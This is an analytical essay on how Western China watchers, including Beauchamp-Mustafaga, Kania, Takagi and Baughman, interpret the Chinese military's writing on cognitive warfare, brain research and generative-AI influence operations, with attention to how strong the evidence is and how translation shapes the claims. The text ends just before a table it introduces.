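# How Western China watchers read the Chinese military's cognitive warfare ambitions

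## What the Chinese military means by cognitive warfare and what outsiders can see of it

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to win a conflict, or avoid fighting one, by changing what an opponent's leaders, soldiers and citizens perceive, believe and decide. Officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have written about it since the mid-2000s, and in more depth since the mid-2010s. Some of them expect AI and brain science to turn propaganda and deception into something closer to direct control of the enemy's mind. Little of this writing is official policy, and nearly all of it is in Chinese, so readers abroad depend on a fairly small number of analysts to translate it and judge how seriously to take it.

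Elsa Kania, an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has studied the PLA's interest in AI and biotechnology. Koichiro Takagi, a former planner on Japan's Joint Staff, was a colonel in the Ground Self-Defense Force when his article *New Tech, New Concepts* appeared in 2022. Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Department of the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote *China's Social-Media Attacks Are Part of a Larger 'Cognitive Warfare' Campaign* (2023) with Peter Singer of the think tank New America. The Jamestown Foundation in Washington publishes *China Brief*, a journal in which several specialists have followed particular Chinese units and papers.

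One of those contributors is Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the Pentagon. Three of his works provide much of the groundwork: the *China Brief* article *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), the RAND report *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023), and testimony to a congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024).

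### The terms

An increasingly common Chinese scheme divides war into physical, information and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain is the human mind, treated as a place where armies fight. It includes morale, leadership and public opinion. Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, defined it in 2017 as "the area in which feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist", in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's translation.

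Cognitive domain operations are military activities in the cognitive domain. The phrase has no official definition, because the PLA's dictionary of military terms dates from 2011 and the phrase caught on later. In the RAND report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats it as a catch-all for both manipulated information and devices that act on the body, such as lasers and microwave weapons. Some PLA writers extend it further, to "reading" the brain (understanding how an adversary thinks), "controlling" it (influencing that thinking), "resembling" it (designing better computers modelled on the brain) and "strengthening" it (improving their own side's mental performance). Both Chinese and foreign writers use "cognitive warfare" as a looser name for the same activity.

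The goal of cognitive warfare is mind superiority (*zhinaoquan*), a term modelled on the PLA's older terms for sea, air and information superiority. Translators also render it as "command of the mind", "mental dominance" or "control of the brain", and the choice affects how readers understand the goal. "Control of the brain" suggests a device acting on someone's head, while "command of the mind", which Beauchamp-Mustafaga came to prefer, can simply mean having the advantage in a contest over what people think.

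The PLA set out an earlier framework, the three warfares, in 2003. Psychological warfare targets enemy leaders and troops, public opinion warfare targets the wider population and the international audience, and legal warfare seeks to justify China's actions and discredit the enemy's. How much cognitive warfare adds to this framework is debatable. IDSA's *China and Cognitive Warfare*, an overview from an Indian defence institute, cites the Chinese communications scholar Ceng Qingxiang, who draws a sharp line between psychological warfare, which tries to break soldiers, and cognitive warfare, which tries to change the thinking of everyone in a country. The PLA's own textbooks blur that line. *The Science of Campaigns*, from 2006, already counted political leaders, civilians in the rear and even friendly countries among the targets of psychological warfare.

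The tie to AI is newer. The PLA expects "informatized" (networked) war to be succeeded by "intelligentized" war, in which AI is central, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads cognitive domain operations as an update of the three warfares for that era. The reasoning is roughly that as machines take over the fighting, human casualties fall, and destroying the enemy's equipment no longer forces a surrender. War also becomes faster and more complicated, so the few people who still make decisions matter more and become the target worth attacking. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether PLA authors believe that human decisions are becoming more important or only that technology is making them easier to influence.

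The operations can be quite ordinary and need no brain science. In December 2011, PLA-affiliated researchers proposed deceiving commanders by imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders. An officer who believed he heard a familiar superior order a withdrawal might give up a position without a fight. Social media accounts can also target the public by manufacturing support for the candidates Beijing prefers, as press reports alleged of Taiwan's elections in November 2018.

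### An American idea and what the PLA did with it

The Chinese military's vocabulary for cognitive warfare came from the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the cognitive domain to the Department of Defense's *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), a report to Congress that placed it beside the physical and information domains. Wilson's *Network Centric Warfare* (2004), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that this kind of warfare uses computing power and networked communications to give US forces a shared awareness of the battle space. Its proponents promised that this awareness would lead to better decisions, so their scheme had to include the mind of the decision-maker. In 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on information operations went further, describing the cognitive dimension as the most important of three and listing psychological operations and deception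 among the ways to act on it.

The Americans, however, were describing a layer of the information environment and did not treat the mind as a domain in its own right, like the sea or the air. Baughman and Singer write that the PLA departs from this by putting cognitive warfare on a par with the other domains.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga divides the development of Chinese thinking on cognitive warfare into three phases. In the first, which he dates from 2005, PLA authors stayed close to the American sense of the term. They wrote about how commanders perceive and decide in wartime, and did not see the internet as the main way to reach those commanders.

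The second phase, from 2013 to 2016, grew out of fear that the regime could be overthrown. PLA writers had noticed the role of social media in Iran's 2009 protests, and the Arab Spring deepened their worry that the United States was using such tools to bring down governments. Zeng and a colleague, Shi Haiming, wrote about "national cognitive security" in 2013. In a 2014 book on mind superiority, they blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union on a long and imperceptible American attack on its people's beliefs. The remedies were largely domestic. Zeng's list, as IDSA summarises it, includes firmer ideology, national pride, vigilance against "historical nihilism" (the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine it), and research on cognitive defence.

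PLA authors then saw that the methods they feared from the United States could also be used offensively against others. The concept had first meant misleading a general in battle, but articles in the military journals *China Military Science* (2016) and *National Defense* (2019) extended it to influencing whole enemy populations in peacetime.

This history is drawn from publications, so it depends on which ones a foreign analyst can get. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no access to a 2012 book on cognitive domain operations by Lu Jixuan of the Nanjing Political Institute, but by the time of the RAND report thought that Lu had coined the concept and that Zeng had borrowed it. The phases also overlap. PLA articles on generative AI from 2023, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga surveyed for the testimony, still focus mostly on the threat from America.

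Beauchamp-Mustafaga has also changed his account of the motive. The RAND report attributes Chinese interest largely to US concepts, while his testimony describes it as fundamentally about keeping the party in power. Both explanations could hold if the PLA took its terms from American manuals but felt the need to act because the party feared revolt. PLA authors did not always read the manuals carefully. He found that one group had wrongly attributed a focus on the cognitive domain to a 2016 US Army publication, apparently because they had relied on other Chinese writers.

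### What the sources can show

In the testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga separates inputs, the theory and research from which a capability might grow, from outputs, the operations that others observe. He works mainly from inputs because, he argues, reasoning back from observed behaviour is always late and incomplete. But an idea in a paper may never be put into practice, so for the RAND report he graded Chinese texts by the author's affiliation, the place of publication, government funding and the author's record on the subject. He excluded an article on AI and psychological warfare by a humanities scholar at a forestry university.

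Textbooks carry the most institutional weight because they show what the PLA is prepared to teach its officers, but they are updated slowly and worded vaguely. *The Science of Campaigns* mentions the cognitive domain only once. Interpretations of the 2020 edition of the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* can depend on a few words. In the RAND report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga cited its list of domains ending with *zhi*, which he translated as "knowledge/cognitive" and took as a sign of growing interest. In his testimony a year later, he cited the same edition's list of new domains, which runs from space and the deep sea to biology and "intelligence", as evidence of rival views. He told the commission that some PLA researchers call the mind the new focus of war, but that this is not yet the official position.

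Signed essays in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, are more current. They show which arguments the editors will print and, when the author holds a senior post, how one part of the military may be thinking. But each essay is still one officer's argument and does not commit anyone to a budget or a plan.

Books by Chinese military theorists give the fullest account of the PLA's ambitions for cognitive warfare. Zeng writes of changing a society's values, traditions and political system, and of targeting "even people around the world". But these books are poor evidence of what the PLA is committed to doing, because the theorists are promoting their own ideas. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds that much of the literature reads like an internal marketing pitch, and he could not establish whether its boldest writers represent mainstream PLA thought or are outliers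 competing for resources.

Technical papers, patents and research grants can show that work was done and sometimes that it was funded, but its purpose is harder to establish. Between 2012 and 2014, a state grant appears to have supported 13 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology in work on subliminal messages, which produced at least nine articles. The grant's title suggests that the aim was to cultivate "core values" in the PLA's own soldiers, though a reader who saw only the articles might infer a weapon aimed at foreigners. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the work has clear offensive potential. Several of the patents he found concern a more ordinary tool, leaflets, and one of these is for a remote-controlled powered parachute that scatters them.

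Procurement requests are a step closer to actual use. A unit that asks suppliers for a system needs it and probably has some money to buy it, but the request is not evidence that anyone delivered the system or that it worked.

Only observed operations show that the PLA has actually done something, and even then people can dispute who acted, why, and to what effect. The United States has accused Chinese forces of dazzling its pilots with lasers, which may or may not have been meant as psychological warfare. In November 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, reportedly said that Chinese troops had used a microwave weapon to drive Indian soldiers off a hilltop on the border, leaving them vomiting within 15 minutes. The Indian army called the claim baseless, and an Indian official described the story as a psychological operation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the full details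 will probably never come out. He also concedes that the PLA may be doing things that leave no public trace, so thin evidence of a weapon does not prove that none exists.

### A book mistaken for a plan

The best-known misreading of a Chinese military text concerns *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published in 1999. They argued that future wars would increasingly rely on non-military means such as hacking, currency speculation, control of the media and even terrorism. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unrestricted Warfare is Not China's Master Plan*, three publishers added the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America". Takagi points out that the colonels were not specialists in strategic analysis, that the views were their own, and that China never adopted the book as official strategy. The subtitle also misstates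 their argument, which was for using unlimited means for limited ends. Small Wars Journal's *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) quotes their warning against "objectives which are unrestricted in time and space".

Dismissing the book would also be a mistake. Nan Li's *Unrestricted Warfare And Chinese Military Strategy* (2002), a commentary published by RSIS in Singapore, read it as one side of an argument within the PLA. The dominant school was preparing for short, high-technology wars against weaker neighbours. The colonels who wrote the book had taken part in the 1996 exercises in the Taiwan Strait, in which two American aircraft carriers intervened, and they were asking what China should do when it was the weaker side. Li thought that many political officers might share their outlook and that the PLA would probably absorb parts of it, such as cyber warfare. On this reading,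 the book is good evidence that the PLA was debating how to fight, but not that it had decided to adopt the colonels' ideas.

Takagi cites the episode as a warning but argues that intelligentized warfare is a different case, because the government took up the term in its defence white paper of July 2019. The white paper says only that such warfare is "on the horizon". Beauchamp-Mustafaga, in research he finished in December 2021, found that the PLA had not yet formally and publicly embraced it as the current form of war. The 2019 sentence is decent evidence that China's leaders expect AI to change war, but it does not commit them to everything theorists have written under the term, such as controlling an enemy president's will.

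### Three questions

Claims about Chinese cognitive warfare often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the PLA wants to wage it, whether the PLA can, and whether it would decide a war. Textbooks, essays and grants help answer the first. Technical papers, procurement and observed operations are better evidence for the second, and a theorist's confidence is very weak evidence. No Chinese document can settle the third, because the answer depends on how the people under attack respond.

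A writer may be alarmed about one of these and sceptical about another. Beauchamp-Mustafaga has little doubt that the PLA is interested in cognitive warfare, but he finds little public evidence that it is investing in or deploying most of the technologies its researchers discuss. He expects that most of them would change China's strategic behaviour little, even if China built them. He worries that leaders in Beijing might come to believe they can predict or steer an adversary's decisions, and take risks in a crisis because of that belief.

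## Evidence from brain research programmes: Elsa Kania

In *Minds at War*, published in the US National Defense University journal *PRISM*, Kania (2020) looks for evidence that laboratories, scientists and funding support military theories of a war over minds. She argues that the PLA hopes to gain an advantage over the United States by combining brain science, AI and biotechnology.

The argument starts from PLA writers' expectation that AI will speed up war until commanders struggle to keep up. Some would hand tactical decisions to machines and keep people in charge of strategy, but officers would still have to work much more closely with computers than they do now. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted in 2017 that a hybrid of human and machine intelligence would be the highest form of intelligence.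 This is why the PLA is interested in connecting brains to computers and in improving its own soldiers' mental performance. Brain research could also help it win mind superiority over an enemy.

*Minds at War* draws on Kania's earlier publications, though it treats propaganda only briefly. She wrote about the three warfares for *China Brief* in 2016. Her report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) covered military AI, including some PLA thinkers' expectation that combat would outpace human thought. In 2019 she and Wilson VornDick published a *China Brief* article on the PLA and gene editing.

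### What the article rests on

Most of the article's 137 notes cite Chinese sources, which are of uneven value. Some are speeches by senior officers or essays in *PLA Daily*. Others are university notices, journal papers, dissertations and a city government's action plan. The latter are often better evidence because they name scientists, projects and sometimes sponsors. For example, the Science and Technology Commission was funding a programme that included military brain science and human enhancement. It also funded research at Tsinghua University on human-machine interaction.

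Readers cannot check all of Kania's evidence. For the commission's expert groups and a 2016 dissertation on human enhancement from the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, she writes only that details are available on request. She infers from scattered references that the PLA has its own brain project alongside China's civilian one. She considers the indications robust but acknowledges that nobody has officially announced such a project.

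Kania considers these ideas relatively authoritative, because high-level scientists and strategists had been repeating them for nearly a decade, but unlikely to be official doctrine. She says such concepts often start with one prominent researcher, become a subject of general debate, and may eventually enter official plans.

### Two meanings of "brain control"

Kania takes four aims of military brain research from a 2016 article in *PLA Daily*. They overlap with the list Beauchamp-Mustafaga drew from other PLA writers, but split "control" into two aims. The examples below come from elsewhere in Kania's own article.

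| Aim | Chinese term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the brain | 仿脑 | Build computers that work more like brains | The Tianjic chip, with a brain-inspired design |
| Control by the brain | 脑控 (*naokong*) | Steer machines with brain signals | Robots and vehicles that respond to an operator's brainwaves |
| Enhance the brain | 超脑 | Improve the mental performance of one's own side | The drug modafinil; magnetic stimulation of the brain |
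| Control the brain | 控脑 (*kongnao*) | Interfere with another person's mind | A general's forecast of "brain-control weaponry" |

*Naokong* and *kongnao* consist of the same two characters in opposite order, and both easily translate as "brain control". *Naokong* means control by the brain, as when a soldier steers a drone by thought, while *kongnao* means control of the brain by someone else. Translators sometimes also use "brain control" for mind superiority. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, opens with a 2020 line from the party journal *Qiushi* about a coming "battle for brain control", which probably refers to mind superiority.

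Most of the laboratory work that Kania describes is *naokong*, which depends on brain-computer interfaces. *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines these as technology that lets brains and computers communicate directly, without speech, touch or the other senses. The contact points are on or inside the skull. One of Kania's sources, a 2015 article on a Chinese military website with a headline about making "brain control" a reality, is about technology that lets people operate robots.

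Much of the rest of the article also concerns the PLA's own people and machines. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology imagined a "combat brain" that would help commanders understand the battlefield. Tianjin University and a state electronics company built Brain Talker, a chip that decodes brainwaves. Scientists from the Academy of Military Medical Sciences worked with a company whose products train attention and memory.

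A long section on biotechnology has even less to do with enemy minds. It covers gene editing, China's national gene bank and the 2016 dissertation, whose author saw "great potential" in gene editing for making soldiers more effective. It also discusses the 2017 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, which mentions genetic attacks on specific ethnic groups. Kania observes that such texts are vague, probably on purpose, about whether they warn of an attack on China or recommend that China develop the weapon.

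### How far the research is from a weapon

A team led by Hu Dewen at the National University of Defense Technology has worked on brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years. The team uses electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and a computer interprets the recording as a command. The team's system could operate a robot, drive a vehicle or run a computer. A researcher at the PLA's Information Engineering University has reportedly controlled a drone with a brain-computer interface.

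Such systems might one day help soldiers operate equipment, though Kania names no unit that had adopted one. They are poorly suited to attacking the mind because they need a cooperative user wearing electrodes, and they carry signals from the brain to a machine. An attacker would have to send a signal into the brain of someone who is far away, unwilling and not wired to anything.

An experiment at Zhejiang University comes closest to one mind controlling another. Kania describes how researchers implanted microelectrodes in the brain of a live rat and linked them by computer to a human "manipulator", who directed the animal through a maze. She cites the experiment as evidence that direct communication between brains may be technically possible, while discussing "brain networking", the idea that commanders and their units could exchange information brain to brain. Wu Haitao, a military medical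 researcher who promotes the idea, concedes that the technology is "far from mature". Using the rat method as a weapon would require operating on every victim first, and directing an animal through a maze falls far short of changing what a person believes.

The China Brain Project is a civilian programme, planned to run from 2016 to 2030. Mu-Ming Pu, the neuroscientist who led its design, describes its "two wings" as brain science and its overlap with AI. Kania thought the project might eventually receive billions, but she recorded delays. The government decided on it in 2013 and formally launched it in 2016, but seems to have fallen behind in planning its implementation. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024), dates the funding to 2021. So when Kania wrote, the project was still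 largely a plan, with some early programmes and laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai.

Its military side is hard to identify because the same people and topics serve both civilian and military purposes. Wu Shengxi, a professor at the Fourth Military Medical University, takes part in both the civilian project and the undeclared military one. Wu has also worked with a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a brain region involved in motivation and decision-making. That research could interest a psychological warfare planner, but the news release Kania cites for it is about autism.

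Kania's most direct evidence for *kongnao* is a prediction by Major General He Fuchu. He had headed the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and by 2017 was vice president of the Academy of Military Science, which leads the PLA's research. That year he wrote that war would spread to the "domain of consciousness" and that "the human brain will become a new combat space". Kania also quotes his forecast of "a new brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with people's consciousness and control it.

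He Fuchu's prediction matters because he had sat on the Science and Technology Commission since 2016 and may have influenced what it funded. But his research was in genomics and bioinformatics, and the passages Kania quotes do not describe a device or how to make one. Her note for the phrase "brain-control weaponry" refers to an article by Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, so it does not show where He Fuchu made the prediction.

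Two other pieces of evidence are less vivid but probably more useful. Zhou Jin, a neural engineering researcher at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, contributed to a Science and Technology Commission expert group on psychological warfare and cognitive technology. The PLA had therefore at least put a brain scientist to work with specialists in influencing enemies, although what the group produced is unknown. In 2013, two researchers at the Third Military Medical University listed altering and damaging brains as branches of military cognitive neuroscience, alongside monitoring and training them. Kania's evidence for *kongnao* therefore mostly shows that the PLA was interested in it.

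In her conclusion, Kania calls the technologies "quite nascent" and says that turning them into usable capabilities may be slow and difficult for any bureaucracy. She writes that it "remains to be seen" whether parts of the PLA's thinking are feasible at all, and thinks that the party's ideological constraints could stifle creativity. She is nonetheless impressed by the PLA's effort, as it had reorganised its research system, recruited younger and civilian scientists, and promoted scientists to senior posts.

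### "Brain control" in Washington

American officials took up the phrase almost two years later. In December 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) placed the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes under export controls. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse to grant one. The bureau justified the controls by saying that the institutes used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry".

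The rule contains only those few words on the subject. The government may list an organisation only on the basis of "specific and articulable facts", but it published none about brain control. The eleven institutes cover fields such as toxicology, blood transfusion and veterinary research. The academy's Institute of Military Cognition and Brain Science, where Zhou worked, is not among them, unless it appears under another name.

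"Purported" leaves open whether American officials believed that the weapons existed, and "brain-control" could mean weapons that act on the brain or weapons that a soldier operates with it. According to the Indian research centre CCAS, a senior US official told the *Financial Times* that China was trying to develop "future military applications" including gene editing, human performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. In Kania's article, all three serve mainly to improve the PLA's own forces. The official's list therefore fits *naokong* better than mind control, though it does not establish what the rule meant.

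In the U.S. Commerce Department's press release, *Commerce Acts to Deter Misuse of Biotechnology, Other U.S. Technologies*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of China's control over its people and its repression of ethnic and religious minorities. The release does not mention brain-control weapons. Officials may have had classified evidence for the phrase, but outsiders cannot assess it.

In its December 2024 report, the Pentagon added a second phrase, "neurocognitive warfare". It described the PLA as "exploring" a range of these capabilities, which would use neuroscience and psychology against adversaries (quoted in Washington Times, 2024). "Exploring" fairly describes what Kania had found. But the new label covers both neuroscience and psychology, and armies have long used psychology against each other, so it gives little idea of how much of this activity is new.

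In June 2025, the Washington Times (2025) then built a much more frightening story on these two official statements. It reported that "new weaponry and capabilities" were bringing China closer to winning without fighting, and that the goal, according to analysts, was world domination. Further down, it acknowledged that the Commerce notice and the Pentagon report were the only official details in public, and that neither included an explanation. It also said the Pentagon had "disclosed" the China Brain Project, although Chinese scientists had already described it in the journal *Neuron* in 2016.

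The Washington Times did have evidence of its own, from three PLA reports from 2019. One predicts that both sides in a war will try to take over the enemy's way of thinking and intervene directly in the thoughts of its leaders. This is *kongnao*, and it is at least as bold as anything from He Fuchu, but it is again a prediction. Another is about operating machines by thought. The third is about technology at a state electronics company that, according to the newspaper's own description, measures a person's brain activity and uses the signals to control weapons. It is called "brain confrontation" technology, which sounds like an attack on the brain. The newspaper presents all three as "brain warfare".

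The same article also includes TikTok, fentanyl and Chinese students abroad. Used this broadly, "cognitive warfare" covers almost anything China does that might harm the United States. Evidence that the PLA can steer a robot with brainwaves has no bearing on one interviewee's claim that a video app makes Americans "angry and stupid".

### The case for doubt

Even some of the most alarmed writers do not claim that China has these weapons in quantity. The CCP BioThreats Initiative, a think tank of former intelligence and military specialists that the newspaper quotes on sound weapons, had earlier called the party and the PLA "world leaders" in developing what it calls NeuroStrike weapons. But according to NTD's *China Is Developing Brain Control Weapons, Threatening US and Indo-Pacific Allies*, the think tank conceded in the same report that China lacks the defence industry to match its ambitions.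 That agrees with Beauchamp-Mustafaga's doubts about investment and deployment.

Landoni's *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, published by the Torino World Affairs Institute (T.wai) in July 2026, takes the PLA's brain research seriously without treating it as a weapon. Landoni argues that the PLA's interest in the brain, once marginal, has become more central to its thinking. Sceptics, some of them inside the PLA, had dismissed it as the hobby of a few enthusiasts recycling ideas the Americans had already dropped. Landoni writes that a wider network of military universities and state-supported laboratories now does the work, and that advances in drugs and neurotechnology have made it more plausible. NATO's researchers are also interested in neuroscience, but in Landoni's reading they still think of cognitive warfare mainly as a contest over information, while PLA writers give more weight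 to the brain as an organ.

Landoni also describes "cognitive modelling", in which researchers try to build computer models of how a particular target perceives, remembers and decides. Planners could then test a message on the model before sending it. Cognitive modelling needs no device in or near the target's head, so it avoids the main obstacle to *kongnao*. It still requires detailed knowledge of how the target thinks, and Landoni repeats RAND's judgement that China's abilities here are uncertain and may be limited. More generally, Landoni warns against assuming that the boldest claims are achievable or that speculative concepts "already amount to operational capabilities".

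The claim that the subject has become more central is harder to assess. Landoni describes the growth as partly quantitative but gives no count of papers, grants or staff. Kania had already described several of the laboratories in the note in 2020, including those at the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The PLA's brain research may well have expanded since then, but showing by how much would require budgets or publication counts.

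## Evidence from military books and newspapers: Koichiro Takagi and Josh Baughman

Takagi and Baughman work mainly from the PLA theories that Chinese strategists publish in books and in *PLA Daily*, whereas Kania looked for the laboratories and grants behind those theories.

### Winning Taiwan without an invasion

Takagi's April 2022 article starts with the difficulty of conquering Taiwan. The currents and shallow bed of the strait hamper submarines, landing craft are vulnerable to anti-ship missiles, and China has few landing forces for an island of that size. The PLA has no experience of modern war. To keep the United States out, it would probably open with missile, cyber and satellite attacks, but these could enrage the American public and lead to a long war. An attack on the will of leaders and citizens seems to avoid both problems, and Takagi thinks such an option "would have great appeal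 to Chinese policymakers".

That explains the motive well, but it does not make the option available. Takagi acknowledges that political necessity may have led China to overestimate what it can achieve with the theory.

He illustrates the theory with a scenario from a book by Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. A tiny unmanned machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, slips into the rooms of a president, a member of Congress or a senior commander. At the right moment it threatens the target or their family with a weapon, a drug or some form of mind control yet to be determined. It projects text, voice or images to convey the attacker's demands. Since the public might turn on a country that did this, the attacker would also spread fake news to discredit the target's government and prepare citizens to accept its change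 of policy.

Most of this scenario is blackmail. A leader who gives in to a death threat still controls his or her own mind, and the scenario includes no method for the one part that would control a mind directly. It also carries the risk it is meant to avoid. If missile strikes on American forces could bring the United States fully into a war, so could a machine that held the president's family hostage. The plan would then depend on propaganda good enough to prevent the backlash.

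Dong Zhiqiang expressed ideas similar to Pang's in a 2020 essay in *PLA Daily*, the military's own newspaper. Slides published by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for research on export controls, summarise the essay. Dong wrote of blinding the enemy's reconnaissance with masses of drones and feeding the enemy false information. He also wrote of the boldest version of the idea, controlling the enemy's thinking and command decisions directly by means such as virtual reality, electromagnetic waves and nerve agents.

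*PLA Daily* also printed a 2021 essay by Mao Weihao, who thought that military uses of brain science would be hard to achieve soon. Naganuma (2025) cites the essay in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a study of how the PLA conceives of cognitive domain operations. In 2022 Mao co-wrote an essay on the contest of narratives in a "post-truth" age. A PLA writer could evidently take cognitive warfare seriously while doubting that it would depend on neuroscience.

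### From one theorist to state policy

Takagi says that Pang's methods are not an official Chinese plan. But he gives them unusual weight because, when the government took up intelligentized warfare in 2019, Xi Jinping "officially adopted the theory" that Pang had studied for nearly two decades.

Beijing has adopted the broad term "intelligentized warfare", but Takagi notes that the government has never defined it. The definitions that include the cognitive domain come from individual researchers, and Naganuma points out that the 2019 white paper mentions intelligentized warfare but has no passage on cognitive warfare. In October 2022 Xi told the party congress that the PLA should give more weight to combat capabilities in new domains, but it was Liu Haijiang, in a *PLA Daily* essay the following February, who explained that these included the cognitive domain.

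A government might embrace intelligentized warfare because it wants drones, faster targeting and better command systems. The Pentagon read the concept that way in its 2021 report on the Chinese military, which defined it as the wider use of AI and other advanced technology in war and did not mention the cognitive domain. Takagi treats this omission as a blind spot in American analysis. He may be right, but the Pentagon's definition could also be roughly accurate if the official concept is mostly about machines. The adoption of the concept in 2019 does not show that anyone in authority had read Pang's scenario or approved of it.

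### Tank or bomber

Takagi's most useful contribution is to ask whether AI in intelligentized warfare is more like the tank or the bomber. In 1940 the French had better tanks than the Germans but used them to support infantry. The Germans had built a new way of fighting around the tank, and they broke through the Ardennes Forest, where the French did not expect them. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing capitals would terrify citizens into demanding peace, but air raids in the Second World War did not have that effect.

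Douhet is the closer match for cognitive warfare, since he too expected a new machine to act directly on an enemy's will. Takagi first wrote that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing. By 2025 he had changed this to "solely" because of strategic bombing, which is easier to defend because Japan surrendered days after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion.

Takagi also uses the tank to defend his method. Germany developed its theory of tank warfare in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles banned it from owning tanks, and even in 1939 armoured forces made up less than a tenth of its troops. An analyst who counted equipment would have missed what was coming, so he concludes that the future of war lies in military thought. But an analyst who read military thought in the 1920s would also have found Douhet, who wrote with at least as much confidence as the tank theorists. Reading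 theorists can help an analyst learn which ideas to watch, but it cannot show which of them will work.

Takagi does offer one piece of evidence about China's means. Influencing people individually takes detailed personal information, and China has collected confidential records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, data on 383 million people from a hotel company, and sensitive data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Chinese technology companies have processed such data for intelligence work, and China has used it to identify CIA agents abroad. That is a real capability, but using data to identify agents is a different task from using it to change voters' minds.

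### Baughman's two papers

Baughman's *How China Wins the Cognitive Domain* (January 2023) sets out eight characteristics of Chinese cognitive warfare and treats the threat as current. Its endnotes rely largely on one signed article in *PLA Daily*, whose theory pages publish a lot of speculation. On 4 August 2022, for instance, the newspaper's military forum page carried a series on cognitive domain operations, a column for contending views, and an essay predicting that "fan wars", in which online followers of rival people or causes clash across borders, would play a pivotal role in future conflict (*PLA Daily*, 2022). That essay does not prove that the PLA was preparing for fan wars, and a single essay on cognitive warfare should be read with the same caution.

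Other writers support the general picture. Naganuma, who cites more than twenty *PLA Daily* essays, finds that they have a fairly consistent aim of making an enemy submit without fighting, or winning with very little fighting. One of the essays, by Liu Shuguang in October 2022, describes selecting and spreading information in peace and war to affect people's judgement and win them over. According to CISTEC, the tasks Liu lists include stirring up hostility between ethnic groups or regions, swaying influential individuals, and holding large exercises to unsettle a society. Baughman's source was therefore not unusual, but these essays describe how cognitive operations ought to work, and Baughman's title turns such a description into a statement that China wins.

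His second paper, *China's ChatGPT War* (August 2023), draws on several PLA media sources and is the more careful of the two. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, Baughman found seven areas in which PLA writers expected generative AI to matter:

- interaction between people and machines
- decision-making
- network attack and defence
- the cognitive domain
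- logistics
- space
- training

In the cognitive domain, they discussed mass-producing false news stories, images and video to mislead the public, damage a government's image, change people's views, divide society and bring down the regime. They discussed impersonation mainly under network warfare, where AI could write phishing messages tailored to each victim and build bots and websites that trick people into giving up information.

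Baughman also reports that the PLA writers worried about the PLA's shortage of data, which is partly due to its limited combat experience. They raised a second problem, which they called optimization. People have to label, adjust and interpret the data, and too few professional users were working with the systems to make them fit for the field. The writers also feared losing control of AI in battle and repeatedly insisted on keeping a human involved.

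Baughman also points to party censorship. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "socialist core values", and he quotes a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's language models cannot count to ten, because eight and nine would bring up the Tiananmen protests of 1989. He doubts that censorship will hold back purely technical uses. It might interfere more with cognitive operations, since a model posing as a Taiwanese voter has to be able to discuss subjects the party forbids naturally.

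The paper concludes cautiously that the PLA wants to be first to use generative AI widely on the battlefield but will wait until it fully trusts the technology. In an interview with the magazine, Baughman was blunter about fake content, calling it "something they can do today". The two statements are compatible because a commander who lets AI choose targets needs it to be right, while a propagandist can put out a thousand false stories and lose little if most of them fail. China could produce the material in 2023, but that doesn't mean anyone would believe it.

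By 2025 Baughman was using stronger language in public. According to The Washington Times, he argues in a chapter of the book *Human, Machine, War* that the PLA expects final victory to come from destroying an adversary's will to fight. The newspaper also reports his warning that failure to understand this kind of war could let China conquer American allies, or even the United States, without firing a shot.

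The attribution of another statement to him is less certain. The newspaper quotes him as saying in an interview that cognitive warfare "poses a unique threat to America and its allies" and aims to influence how people think, not what they think, but later attributes the same two sentences to Robert Bebber, a Navy intelligence officer. They may well be Bebber's, because the newspaper also repeats, almost word for word, a passage on the changing character of war from his Hudson Institute report, *Cognitive Competition, Conflict, and War*.

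### A year of *PLA Daily*, counted

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, to judge how common ideas were instead of relying on one striking essay. Of these articles, 132 discussed the military use of AI, and he sorted many of them by the use they described. The shares below are calculated from his figures, assuming that no article falls into two categories.

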